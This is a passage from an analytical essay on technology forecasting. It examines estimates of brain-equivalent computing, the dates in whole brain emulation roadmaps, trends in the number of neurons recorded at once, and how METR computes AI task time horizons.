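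Moravec used chess to check his brain estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if the brain estimate had been 3 billion MIPS, an efficiency of one thousandth would have seemed just as plausible. The chess match is therefore weak evidence about which threshold is right.

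Moravec tried to predict when such a computer would cost $1,000, because he doubted that anyone would dedicate a supercomputer to work a person can do. AI researchers' machines had reached about 500 MIPS by 1998. If such a machine cost about $1,000, performance at that price had to double 17.6 times to reach the threshold. That would happen around 2016 if it doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec believed that computer performance was doubling every year, yet he predicted the 2020s, so his forecast allowed for some slowing.

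Computers reached the forecast processing speed on time. A formula that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to real computers converts the threshold of 100 million MIPS to about 30 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 5070, a graphics card launched in March 2025 at a list price of $549, has a theoretical peak of 31 trillion. A complete computer with this card probably costs between $1,000 and $2,000 in late 2026, after the price rises of the memory shortage, and $1,000 in 1998 is about $2,000 in today's money. The comparison is fair for image processing, which was Moravec's yardstick. A main processor with sixteen cores at 5 gigahertz, each completing four instructions per clock cycle, reaches only 320,000 MIPS, about a three-hundredth of the threshold.

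Memory is much further behind. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. He observed that computers had always had roughly one megabyte of memory per MIPS. By that ratio, a machine with 100 million MIPS would also have 100 terabytes. The RTX 5070 has 12 gigabytes. At the DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026, $1.90 per gigabit, 100 terabytes would cost about $1.5 million.

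### The 2008 roadmap

Moravec's threshold is for efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons. He accepted that it was probably too low for simulating the neurons themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom were interested in whole brain emulation, which has to reproduce the workings of a particular brain, so they needed higher thresholds.

Their roadmap describes eleven levels of detail. For most levels, it multiplies the number of parts in the model by the arithmetic each part needs per step and the number of steps per second. According to Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, participants in the workshop behind the roadmap considered three levels the most plausible:

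- A spiking neural network treats neurons as simple units that send pulses to each other. It needs 10^18 FLOP/s.
- An electrophysiological model divides the neurons into 10^15 compartments and updates each one 10,000 times a second. At 1,000 operations per update, it needs 10^22 FLOP/s.
- A model of the metabolome also tracks about a hundred chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments. It needs 10^25 FLOP/s.

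(The roadmap's inputs for the first level actually multiply to 10^19 if every connection is updated at every step. Sandberg and Bostrom call all these figures debatable, order-of-magnitude estimates.)

The roadmap then uses two price series to give the earliest year in which $1 million would buy each speed. The early dates come from supercomputer prices, and the late ones from the prices of commodity computers, the ordinary machines sold in shops. Grace's main text reverses the two series, but a footnote gives them in the correct order.

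| Level | FLOP/s | Supercomputers, as published | Supercomputers, recalculated for $1 million | Commodity computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2052 | 2087 |

The recalculated column uses the roadmap's own formulas for price-performance, in millions of FLOP/s per dollar in year t:

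supercomputers: 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

commodity computers: 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)

The second formula reproduces the commodity dates with a budget of $1 million. The first formula reproduces the published supercomputer dates only with a budget of $100 million, roughly the price of Roadrunner, the machine Sandberg and Bostrom used to set that formula's starting point. With a budget of $1 million, every supercomputer date is about seven and a half years later.

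The published dates span 68 years, from 2019 to 2087. Raising the threshold from 10^18 to 10^25 adds 25 years on the supercomputer series and 45 on the commodity series, or 35 on average. Switching from supercomputers to commodity computers adds 23 years at the lowest threshold and 43 at the highest, or 33 on average. The threshold and the choice of series therefore contribute almost equally. Correcting the budget reduces the span to 61 years, of which about 35 come from the threshold and 26 from the series.

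The two sources of uncertainty also compound each other. Each extra factor of ten in the threshold delays the date by 3.7 years on the fast series and 6.4 years on the slow one, so a forecaster who doesn't know the required level of detail has even more need of an accurate growth rate.

The threshold could also be higher than all three levels. Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded* argues that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule, so a true simulation of the brain would have to work at that scale. The roadmap's figure for simulating single molecules is 10^43 FLOP/s, with dates of 2111 and 2201.

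The fast series has a weakness beyond the budget, because its growth rate comes from the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, which lists speed but not price. Supercomputers were getting faster partly because each new one contained more processors, which cost more money. Sandberg and Bostrom took the price of one machine, Roadrunner, and assumed that performance per dollar would grow as fast as performance had.

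El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer of late 2024, ran at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and cost about $600 million. Its performance per dollar was about 280 times Roadrunner's, which means a doubling every two years. The commodity formula implies a doubling every 23 months, and the supercomputer formula implies one every 13 months. By late 2024, the supercomputer formula was too optimistic by a factor of more than 100, while the commodity formula was within a factor of about three.

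If El Capitan's price-performance keeps doubling every two years, $1 million will buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2042, the same year as the commodity forecast. Graphics cards could bring that date forward. El Capitan's figure is for high-precision arithmetic. At the lower precision of graphics cards, $1 million worth of RTX 5070s at list price already has a peak speed of 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about one-eighteenth of the target. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that an emulation able to run on such hardware could gain several orders of magnitude.

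### AI Impacts' newer prices

In a 2015 analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Grace recalculated the dates using the hourly cost of renting as much computing power as a brain has. AI Impacts had estimated that one FLOP/s cost about 10^−13 dollars an hour. Moravec's threshold of 30 trillion FLOP/s therefore cost $3 an hour, already far less than the cost of a skilled worker. Grace wrote that if Moravec was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

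Grace also found that Moravec's price curve had held up well. It implied a price of about $1 per billion FLOP/s in 2015, compared with AI Impacts' estimate of $3. The two dates differ mainly because they assume different budgets. A $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than the labour it would replace. Grace thought that someone would build a human-level AI once the hardware cost about $1 million, which brings the date forward by more than a decade. Moravec had become more cautious. In a 2009 article that Grace quotes, he put home computers at about 10,000 MIPS and expected them to take another 20 or 30 years to become powerful enough.

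Grace estimated when an hour of computing at each of the roadmap's three levels would cost $100, assuming that prices would keep falling tenfold every four years. The table adds two slower rates. A tenfold fall every 5.7 years matches Epoch AI's trend for AI chips, and a tenfold fall every 10 years is the faster end of the range that AI Impacts later found for 2011 to 2017.

| FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Tenfold fall every 4 years (Grace) | Every 5.7 years | Every 10 years |
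|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 (Kurzweil's threshold) | $1,000 | 2019 | 2021 | 2025 |
| 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 | 2032 | 2045 |
| 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 | 2055 | 2085 |
| 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2072 | 2115 |

Grace's dates for the roadmap's levels, 2027 to 2055, depend on a four-year rate close to the one that made the supercomputer forecast so optimistic. They therefore confirm that forecast less than they seem to. At the slowest of the three rates, the dates range from 2045 to 2115.

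### Sandberg's simulation

The roadmap gave dates for hardware alone. In a working paper six years later, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when emulation itself might arrive. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain input at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each in five steps:

1. Draw a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology with a standard deviation of one level, and convert it to a computing requirement.
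2. Draw a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a random sample, with repeats, from Koh and Magee's historical data on computing per dollar, and fit an S-curve to it. The hardware is ready when the curve, multiplied by the budget, reaches the requirement.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 years in which serious work on scanning begins. Scanning then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. Learning to turn scans into working models has a standard deviation of 30 years.
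5. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

Emulation arrives before 2064 in half of the scenarios in which it arrives at all. Only 2.4% of the probability falls before 2040. Hardware is the last piece to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg also ran the model with Nordhaus's data and with an exponential in place of the S-curve.

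| Hardware data and curve | 25% arrive by | 50% arrive by | 75% arrive by | Hardware never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-curve | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Nordhaus, S-curve | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Koh and Magee, exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

(The percentages in the middle columns leave out scenarios in which emulation never arrives.)

Of the changes Sandberg reports, replacing the S-curve with an exponential moves the median most, delaying it by 51 years. The S-curve gives earlier dates despite its ceiling because it can follow the faster growth of recent decades before levelling off, while a single exponential averages that growth with the slow early decades. Random sampling of the data doesn't capture this uncertainty, because every scenario in a given version uses the same kind of curve. The middle half of the results runs from 2053 to 2080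 with the S-curve and from 2101 to 2129 with the exponential, so the ranges don't overlap.

Changing the data has a more misleading effect. Using Nordhaus's data instead of Koh and Magee's makes the median date for emulation five years earlier, but it also raises the share of scenarios in which the hardware never becomes good enough from 20% to 51%. The median excludes those scenarios, so many slow ones no longer count towards it. Across all scenarios, emulation arrives by 2059 in about a quarter with Nordhaus's data, and by 2064 in 40% with Koh and Magee's.

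It is easy to overlook that some forecast dates apply only if emulation ever arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a probability of about 50% that emulation will exist by 2064 and credits it to the 2008 roadmap. The date matches the median of Sandberg's 2014 model, which has that condition. Without it, the model's probability of emulation by 2064 is 40%, and even that assumes the brain is computable and scans can capture what matters.

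Sandberg says that the predictions should be treated with great caution because the model largely combines his own guesses. The model is useful because others can see those guesses and replace them. It also shows how uncertain the hardware forecasts are. For 2100, the 90% interval for computing per dollar runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 MIPS, a range of 37 orders of magnitude.

### Technologies without a trend line

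Moravec, Grace and the roadmap all based their dates on computing hardware, for which long price series exist. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, objected that emulation depends on a whole network of technologies and that most forecasts cover only a fraction of it. The rest may include a bottleneck, a technology that develops so slowly that it holds up all the others. An emulation can run only when every necessary technology is ready, so leaving one out can make a forecast too early but not too late.

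The effect can be large. If three technologies each have an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2060, the probability that all three will be ready by then is 51%. Adding three more such technologies lowers it to 26%. In practice the chances are linked, because money or better AI could speed up several technologies at once, so the probability would fall less.

Alstott argues that forecasters can identify bottlenecks even when their forecasts are noisy. If most of the technologies needed for brain emulation need about 20 years and one needs about 50, errors of 30% either way don't change which comes last, because the slow one still takes at least 35 years and the others at most 26. Researchers who know the bottleneck can work on it. But the argument only works if forecasters have listed the slow technology, which is harder when there is no data on it.

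Forecasters differ in the factors they list. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) name tiny probes that collect data inside a living brain as one of the two most uncertain factors. They still think emulation will most likely exist by 2063. Sandberg's model does not include such probes as a separate factor.

Sandberg does not cite Alstott, but his model contains a partial answer. It includes scanning and neuroscience, gives each a wide probability distribution, and takes its date from whichever technology arrives last. This is better than leaving them out, because it shows that hardware may not determine the date. But the distributions are guesses, and scanning comes last in only 8% of cases largely because Sandberg guesses that it will take about ten years. He treats scanning as an engineering project similar to others. He doubts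 that anyone can estimate how long the neuroscience will take, because researchers will not know what kind of problem they face until much of the work is done.

Smaller brains can be used to check whether hardware sets the date of emulation. According to the roadmap, a mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human one, which brings its dates forward by 11 years on the supercomputer series and 19 on the commodity series. For a spiking network, those dates are 2008 and 2023. Both have passed, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still treats validated emulations of worms, fish larvae and fruit flies as a goal for the next phase of research. It reports that large clusters of graphics processors have run simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but that the models are severely short of data. Recording and scanning have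 improved greatly since 2008, but not enough to supply that data.

Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are now memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors, not processing speed. Sandberg had left memory out of his model because he thought it would very likely be sufficient many years before processing power was. The roadmap predicted that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for a spiking network. That much memory would cost about $120 million at the DRAM price of the third quarter of 2026, and would have cost $13 million to $19 million even at the earlier price of 20 to 30 cents per gigabit.

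So a bottleneck can also appear in a technology with plenty of data. Sandberg and Bostrom had a long, tidy price series for memory, but it misled them because the trend slowed. They had also noticed that memory's access speed was improving much more slowly than its price, taking 18.9 years to improve tenfold. They warned that updating all the stored data would take longer and longer, but neither the roadmap's dates nor Sandberg's model includes this limit.

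Better AI could remove some of these obstacles. Respondents in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, named brain scanning and computing resources among the constraints on emulation. They expected emulation in the distant future or after human-level AI, if at all, but thought AI could speed up its development. In Sandberg's model, the time needed for neuroscience does not depend on AI's capabilities, so the model's dates would be too late if an AI breakthrough sped up neuroscience.

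## The number of neurons that can be recorded at once

Sandberg's model of brain emulation relies on a guess about how long the neuroscience will take, because most of that work has no trend line. One exception is the number of neurons that can be recorded at once, which has grown since the 1950s and which researchers usually publish. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, Stevenson and Kording (2011) found that this number had doubled about every seven years, and they compared the pattern to Moore's law.

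Later fits to much the same data give doubling times as short as 3.6 years. The number of neurons recorded with microscopes instead of electrodes seems to double in less than two years. If the trend continued until every neuron in a human brain could be recorded at once, the projected date would vary by more than a century depending on which of these doubling times was used.

### What goes into the series

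An electrode close to a neuron can pick up its spikes, which are brief voltage pulses. According to *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026), Stevenson and Kording took counts of simultaneously recorded neurons from 56 studies, starting with single-electrode recordings in the 1950s. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these counts gave a doubling time of 7.4 ± 0.4 years.

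They left out some experiments. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, credits them with dropping any paper if ten earlier ones had recorded more neurons. This rule is looser than the one Koh and Magee used for computing, which kept only records. One missing or mistaken record therefore distorts the trend less, but the line still describes the leading laboratories, and ordinary ones may be years behind.

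Stevenson keeps the list up to date on a web page, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*. The list starts at about 1950, when researchers began to use several electrodes at once, though the page also mentions a simultaneous recording from a frog's nerve in 1929. If the number of neurons had doubled every 7.4 years from two in 1929, it would have reached almost 4,000 by 2010, when the best laboratories recorded a few hundred. Growth from two to 300 over those 81 years means a doubling about every 11 years. The later start makes sense for a forecast of multi-electrode recording, but it shortens the doubling time. Stevenson also asks readers to send in missing results, and they are probably more likely to send famous recent recordings than forgotten ones from the 1970s.

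Each electrode picks up several neurons and each neuron shows up on several electrodes, so the count depends on software that works out which neuron produced each spike, a step called spike sorting. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, warn that the field has no agreed way of doing this and that people still correct much of the output by hand. If laboratories became more generous over the years about what counts as a separate neuron, part of the growth in the count would come from spike sorting. Leenoy Meshulam and William Bialek, in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), add that "recording from N neurons" came to mean different things as methods multiplied.

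This count is also easily confused with others. *Trend Investigation of Biopotential Recording Front-End Channels for Invasive and Non-Invasive Applications* (2023) tracks the amplifier channels on recording devices. No device had more than twenty before 2000, and some now have tens of thousands, but these totals include channels not in use. Neuropixels probes, the silicon needles used for most of the recent electrode records, have thousands of recording sites but read out only some hundreds at a time. Urai and colleagues describe one Neuropixels study that measured about 30,000 mouse neurons over dozens of sessions, not all at once.

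Stevenson and Kording also forecast that physiologists would record about 1,000 neurons at once within about 15 years, or by around 2026. Fifteen years is two doublings on their trend, which started from about 250 neurons. Meshulam and Bialek wrote in 2024 that electrodes could reach about 1,000 cells almost routinely. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that electrode recordings had grown from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand. The forecast was right, or a little cautious. But two doublings are not a severe test, since a doubling time of five years would have predicted 2,000 neurons and looked just as successful.

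### Why the same data give different doubling times

Stevenson later added newer recordings and lowered the estimate to about 6 years. In 2021 Mineault, a neuroscientist, lowered it further, using electrode recordings that Urai and colleagues had collected. Those data build on Stevenson's list, according to Urai's page for them, *largescale_recordings* (2021), so Stevenson and Mineault disagreed mainly about how to fit a curve.

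Stevenson and Kording had fitted log N, where N is the number of neurons, by least squares. Mineault used Poisson regression, a method designed for counts. It assumes that the expected count is μ = e^(a + bt) and that real counts scatter around it as random events do. The best a and b satisfy

Σ(N − μ) = 0 and Σt(N − μ) = 0.

These errors are measured in neurons, whereas errors in log N are ratios. If the curve gives 1,000 neurons for a study that recorded 1,500, it is off by 500. If it gives 10 for a study that recorded 15, it is off by only 5. The logarithmic fit treats the two errors as equal because the ratio is the same. The Poisson fit counts the first a hundred times as much, so its curve follows the large recent recordings and can ignore the small early ones.

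An invented series shows the effect. Suppose the count doubled every ten years until 2000 and every five years after that.

| Year | Neurons recorded | Fit to logarithms | Poisson fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1980 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 16 | 28 | 22 |
| 2020 | 256 | 169 | 252 |
| Doubling time | 10 years, then 5 | 7.7 years | 5.7 years |

The Poisson curve passes close to the last data point but is off by a factor of more than five at the first. When growth has sped up, a Poisson fit gives a shorter doubling time than a logarithmic fit.

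On the real data, Mineault's Poisson regression gave a doubling time of 4.5 years. Another neuroscientist, Matteo Carandini, had asked why progress should follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so Mineault also tried a double exponential, the curve Kurzweil had proposed for computing. This curve fit the early recordings better and implied that the doubling time had shrunk to 3.6 years, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 3.7. Extending the curve put the average recording at a million neurons by 2045, though Mineault noted that limits or new technologies could change this a great deal.

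That interval is far too narrow. If counts followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1,000 neurons, nearly all laboratories would record between 940 and 1,060. Counts from laboratories using different probes in different animals differ by much more than 6%. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty over which curve to use, as do the ranges in Sandberg's model.

Stevenson replied by repeating the analysis with slightly different models and got doubling times from 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. Mineault added this to his post and acknowledged that the new estimates were longer than his own. He said they were still shorter than any published before, so progress was faster than people had thought. That seems fair, but the new estimates support a doubling time of about five years better than one of 3.6.

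Mineault's later work supports the same conclusion. For *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, he and his colleagues used a language model to search 44,000 neuroscience abstracts for large recordings, checked the results by hand and added them to the older lists. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the neuron counts for recordings after 1990 and found a doubling time of 5.2 ± 0.2 years. Because this is an average over more than thirty years, the current doubling time could still be 3.6 years, but the two rates lead to very different forecasts. Mineault and his colleagues expect electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons to be commonplace in 2035. At the slower rate, that number would grow to about 38,000 by 2045, compared with a million on Mineault's earlier curve.

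Most of the recent growth in electrode recordings also depends on one product, the Neuropixels probe. Nine of the ten largest studies in the 2024 data used Neuropixels probes with several needles each. A slope based on these studies partly measures how quickly laboratories adopted one device, and that pace may not last.

Meshulam and Bialek, on the other hand, see essentially the old 7.4-year pace continuing over the last decade. In ten years, the count grows 2.6-fold at 7.4 years per doubling and 3.8-fold at 5.2, a difference that is hard to detect in scattered data. The difference becomes large only when someone extends the trend for a century.

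### Recording with light

The second method is calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, then film the neurons through a microscope. Mineault found that the neuron counts from this method were too scattered for Poisson regression and switched to a model that allows more scatter. The fit did not converge on how much scatter to allow, so he set the amount by hand. He estimated a doubling time of a little under two years and warned that more data could change it greatly. The 2024 analysis gives 1.6 years.

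Mineault credited the speed to the huge markets for phone cameras and fibre optics, which had made good light sensors cheap. Electrodes have no comparable market.

Borthwick reports in *One Million Brain Cells and Counting* that Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University recorded more than a million neurons across a mouse's cortex in 2021. If the record had doubled every two years, it would have reached about four million by 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues still give a figure of about one million for mice that year.

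This does not yet show that the trend has ended, because the 2021 recording was far above the fitted line. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* forecasts imaging of 10 million neurons in 2035. Counting back from there at 1.6 years per doubling puts the line at only about 85,000 neurons in 2024. Typical large studies could therefore keep growing for years without setting a new record. A forecaster who started from the record and used the slope of the line would be applying the growth rate of typical large studies to one unusually large recording.

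### From 10,000 neurons to a whole brain

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain about 86 billion. Going from 10,000 neurons to a whole mouse brain takes 12.8 doublings, and going to a whole human brain takes 23.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Years to a mouse brain | Years to a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 95 | 170 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's update | 77 | 138 |
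| 5.2 years | Mineault and colleagues, 2024 | 66 | 120 |
| 4.5 years | Mineault's Poisson fit, 2021 | 57 | 104 |
| 3.6 years | Mineault's double exponential, 2021 | 46 | 83 |
| 2 years | Optical imaging, rounded up | 26 | 46 |

(The double exponential would arrive sooner than its row suggests, since its doubling time keeps falling.)

Urai and colleagues extrapolated their own chart and put whole-brain recording in mice between two decades and a century away, almost the same range as in the table. Such calculations are easy to get wrong. In an online comment, the neurotechnology researcher Sumner Norman started from 10,000 neurons and a doubling time of 7.4 years and arrived at 2030 for the mouse and 2104 for humans. The mouse date is far too early, because reaching a whole mouse brain would take more than 90 years at that pace. The 74-year gap between the two dates is right, because a human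 brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, which requires about ten more doublings.

The forecast also depends on the starting point, and 10,000 neurons is too low for imaging. From a million neurons, it would take 16.4 doublings to reach a whole human brain, or 33 years at two years per doubling. Mineault thought light-based recording might reach every cell in the human brain within 25 years, which would need a doubling every year and a half.

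For electrodes in people, 10,000 is too high. Norman expected devices suitable for human use within five years to have hundreds or thousands of channels, each recording about one neuron. Starting from 1,000 neurons instead adds 3.3 doublings, or 25 years at the 2011 rate. The records in the series come mostly from animals, and the methods used to set them don't transfer easily to people. Calcium imaging requires genetic changes to the neurons and a clear view of them, and surgeons can't put as many probes into a patient as researchers put into a mouse.

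### What a neuron count leaves out

Forecasts of brain emulation require data on what each neuron does from moment to moment. Calcium signals rise and fall much more slowly than spikes, so Urai and colleagues call calcium imaging only a coarse proxy for spike timing. The million-neuron recording also measured each cell only about twice a second, while electrodes detect individual spikes. Counting a neuron imaged this way as equal to one recorded by an electrode hides most of the difference between the methods.

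One remedy is to count measurements per second. Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, does this in *Building Brains on a Computer*. In the 1980s, electrodes sampled perhaps five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Schons puts today's imaging at about a thousand times that, so the rate has doubled every four years. Measuring all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion measurements a second. Reaching that rate would take another 24 doublings, or 96 years, about three times as long as the imaging estimate based on neuron count.

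Even this figure is uncertain. Schons's example of current imaging is a million cells measured 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements a second, not one million. If the calculation uses 20 million, the rate has doubled every 2.8 years and the wait falls to 55 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective data rate has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling about every two and a half years.

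Depth also limits what microscopes can record. Brain tissue scatters light, so they record mainly from the upper layers, and adding more cells there doesn't extend the recording to the rest of the brain. The million neurons recorded in 2021 were about a tenth of those in the mouse's cortex. Stringer and Pachitariu, in *Analysis methods for large-scale neuronal recordings*, note that electrodes reach deep areas easily and record timing with unmatched precision.

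Recording a large number of neurons doesn't guarantee high coverage, as the worm *C. elegans* shows. It has only about 300 neurons, far fewer than researchers now record in a mouse. Yet Schons writes that the best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it crawls, because its head swings too fast for tracking software to follow. An earlier review, *From calcium imaging to graph topology*, says that researchers can record all the worm's neurons and about 80% of those in a larval zebrafish. The estimates probably differ because some count more strictly than others. Zanichelli and colleagues require more than 90% of neurons to be recorded at once, with every spike resolved, and find that no method has achieved this in any animal.

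Electrodes also take up space. A Neuropixels needle is 70 by 20 micrometres across, so a 5-millimetre length fills 0.007 cubic millimetres of brain. If each needle recorded 500 neurons, recording 70 million neurons would take 140,000 needles with a total volume of 980 cubic millimetres, about twice that of the whole mouse brain. Far fewer needles would be enough to destroy the neurons they were meant to record. Norman cites Markus Meister's measure of this damage, the "butcher number", which is the number of neurons killed for each one recorded.

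In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), Adam Marblestone and colleagues examined how far each recording method could go before resolution, heat or displaced tissue limited it. Thinner electrodes would displace less tissue, and Urai and colleagues accept that recording every neuron in a mammal's cortex with electrodes may be possible in principle. But the trend line contains no information about these limits, because recordings of a few thousand neurons are far below them.

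A new method could also make the number of recorded neurons grow faster than the past trend. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, suggested that molecular biology might advance even faster than computers and make interpreting the data the main problem. One idea is to have each cell record its own activity in a molecule such as DNA, which researchers would read afterwards. Forecasters can't use a series of electrode recordings to predict whether or when this will work.

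More neurons may also add less and less understanding. Stevenson and Kording's main subject was how well a model can predict one neuron's spikes from the activity of the others. In their data, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded:

accuracy ≈ c + k log N

If the number of neurons recorded at once, N, doubles every 7.4 years, log N grows by a fixed amount in that time, so accuracy that rises in proportion to log N improves linearly, not exponentially. Stevenson and Kording expected even this linear improvement to level off once recordings included most of a neuron's inputs. Models that treated each neuron separately gained nothing from a larger recording.

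### Kurzweil's charts of brain scanning

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used different trends to support his forecast that the brain would be reverse-engineered. He charted the resolution of brain scanners that work from outside the skull and the time needed to reconstruct an image from their data. Both had improved roughly exponentially, and he argued that scanning would keep pace with computing.

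Neither chart includes the number of neurons that researchers could record at once. Stevenson and Kording had not yet published their series in 2005, but the studies in it went back half a century. At 7.4 years per doubling, the count would grow less than tenfold between 2005 and 2029, the year Kurzweil predicts for human-level AI.

Sharper brain scans would not replace recordings of individual neurons. Magnetic resonance imaging can cover the whole brain about once a second, but Marblestone and colleagues describe it as far from single-neuron resolution, partly because it detects changes in blood flow. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* says each volume element, or voxel, of such a scan contains tens of thousands of neurons. If a voxel holds 50,000, shrinking it to the size of one neuron would take a 37-fold improvement in each direction, or just over five doublings of resolution. That looks close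 on Kurzweil's chart, but the scanner would still detect blood flow rather than spikes.

The unit also affects how fast progress looks. Halving the width of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight, so for the same scanners, the number of voxels would double in one third of the time that resolution takes to double.

Kurzweil thought that scanning from outside would not be enough, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain from inside its capillaries by the late 2020s. Scanning from inside answers the objection about resolution, but it makes the forecast depend on a technology that neither chart measures and that does not exist in 2026.

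### Wiring maps and the newest forecasts

An emulation also needs a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers make one by slicing dead tissue, imaging the slices and tracing each neuron through them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cost $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome, published in 1986, and about $100 per neuron in recent projects on larval zebrafish. That 165-fold fall over nearly 40 years is equivalent to the cost halving about every five years, but two points can't establish a trend, and the neurons come from different species. Mammalian neurons are larger and more branched, so people must spend more time correcting the computer's tracing.

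At $100 a neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. Schons cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, of $7 billion to $21 billion for correcting a mouse map alone, plus $200 million to $300 million for imaging it. He now thinks the whole job could take about five years and cost $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. He bases this on three recent advances: swelling the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, labelling neurons with protein barcodes, and software that corrects tracing errors. At the old rate of decline, the cost would take more than 30 years to fall that far. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at that price.

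Zanichelli and colleagues report the growth in the number of neurons recorded at once but do not use it to predict when a whole human brain could be recorded. They expect wiring maps of larger and larger brains to become feasible, but they expect single-cell recordings to cover only a small part of those brains "for the foreseeable future". This is one reason they want to start with small animals, where complete recordings and maps could show which biological details matter. For mammals, they want methods that infer what a neuron does from its connections and molecules.

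Schons is more willing to extrapolate. He cites the advances in mapping and "other trendlines", and finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation whose investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 report, gave a similar forecast in May 2026. It put emulations of zebrafish and fruit flies three to eight years away and a human emulation a few decades away.

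Every electrode row in the table puts the recording of a whole human brain more than 80 years away. A human emulation within a few decades would therefore need a way to extend imaging to the deep brain, a new recording method, or a way to infer function from wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function directly from structure an unsolved problem.

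## The length of tasks that AI can finish

METR first published its time horizon in March 2025, so the series is much newer than the count of recorded neurons, but far more AI forecasts depend on it. Within weeks of its publication, the AI Futures Project used it in a model to forecast that AI could be able to replace human programmers as early as 2027. Critics have since questioned METR's choice of tasks, its choice of people to time, and the curves that forecasters fitted to the results.

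### From test results to a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, usually without help from AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours give the task a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that there are usually about four attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the set they studied, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

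Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are variations on one theme, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

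Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The time horizon at a success rate of p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, correspond to an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. At a 50% success rate, the term in brackets is 1, so the horizon is 12 hours. At 80%, the term is 0.25, so the horizon is 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. A system with the same h and a β of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 3.8 hours.

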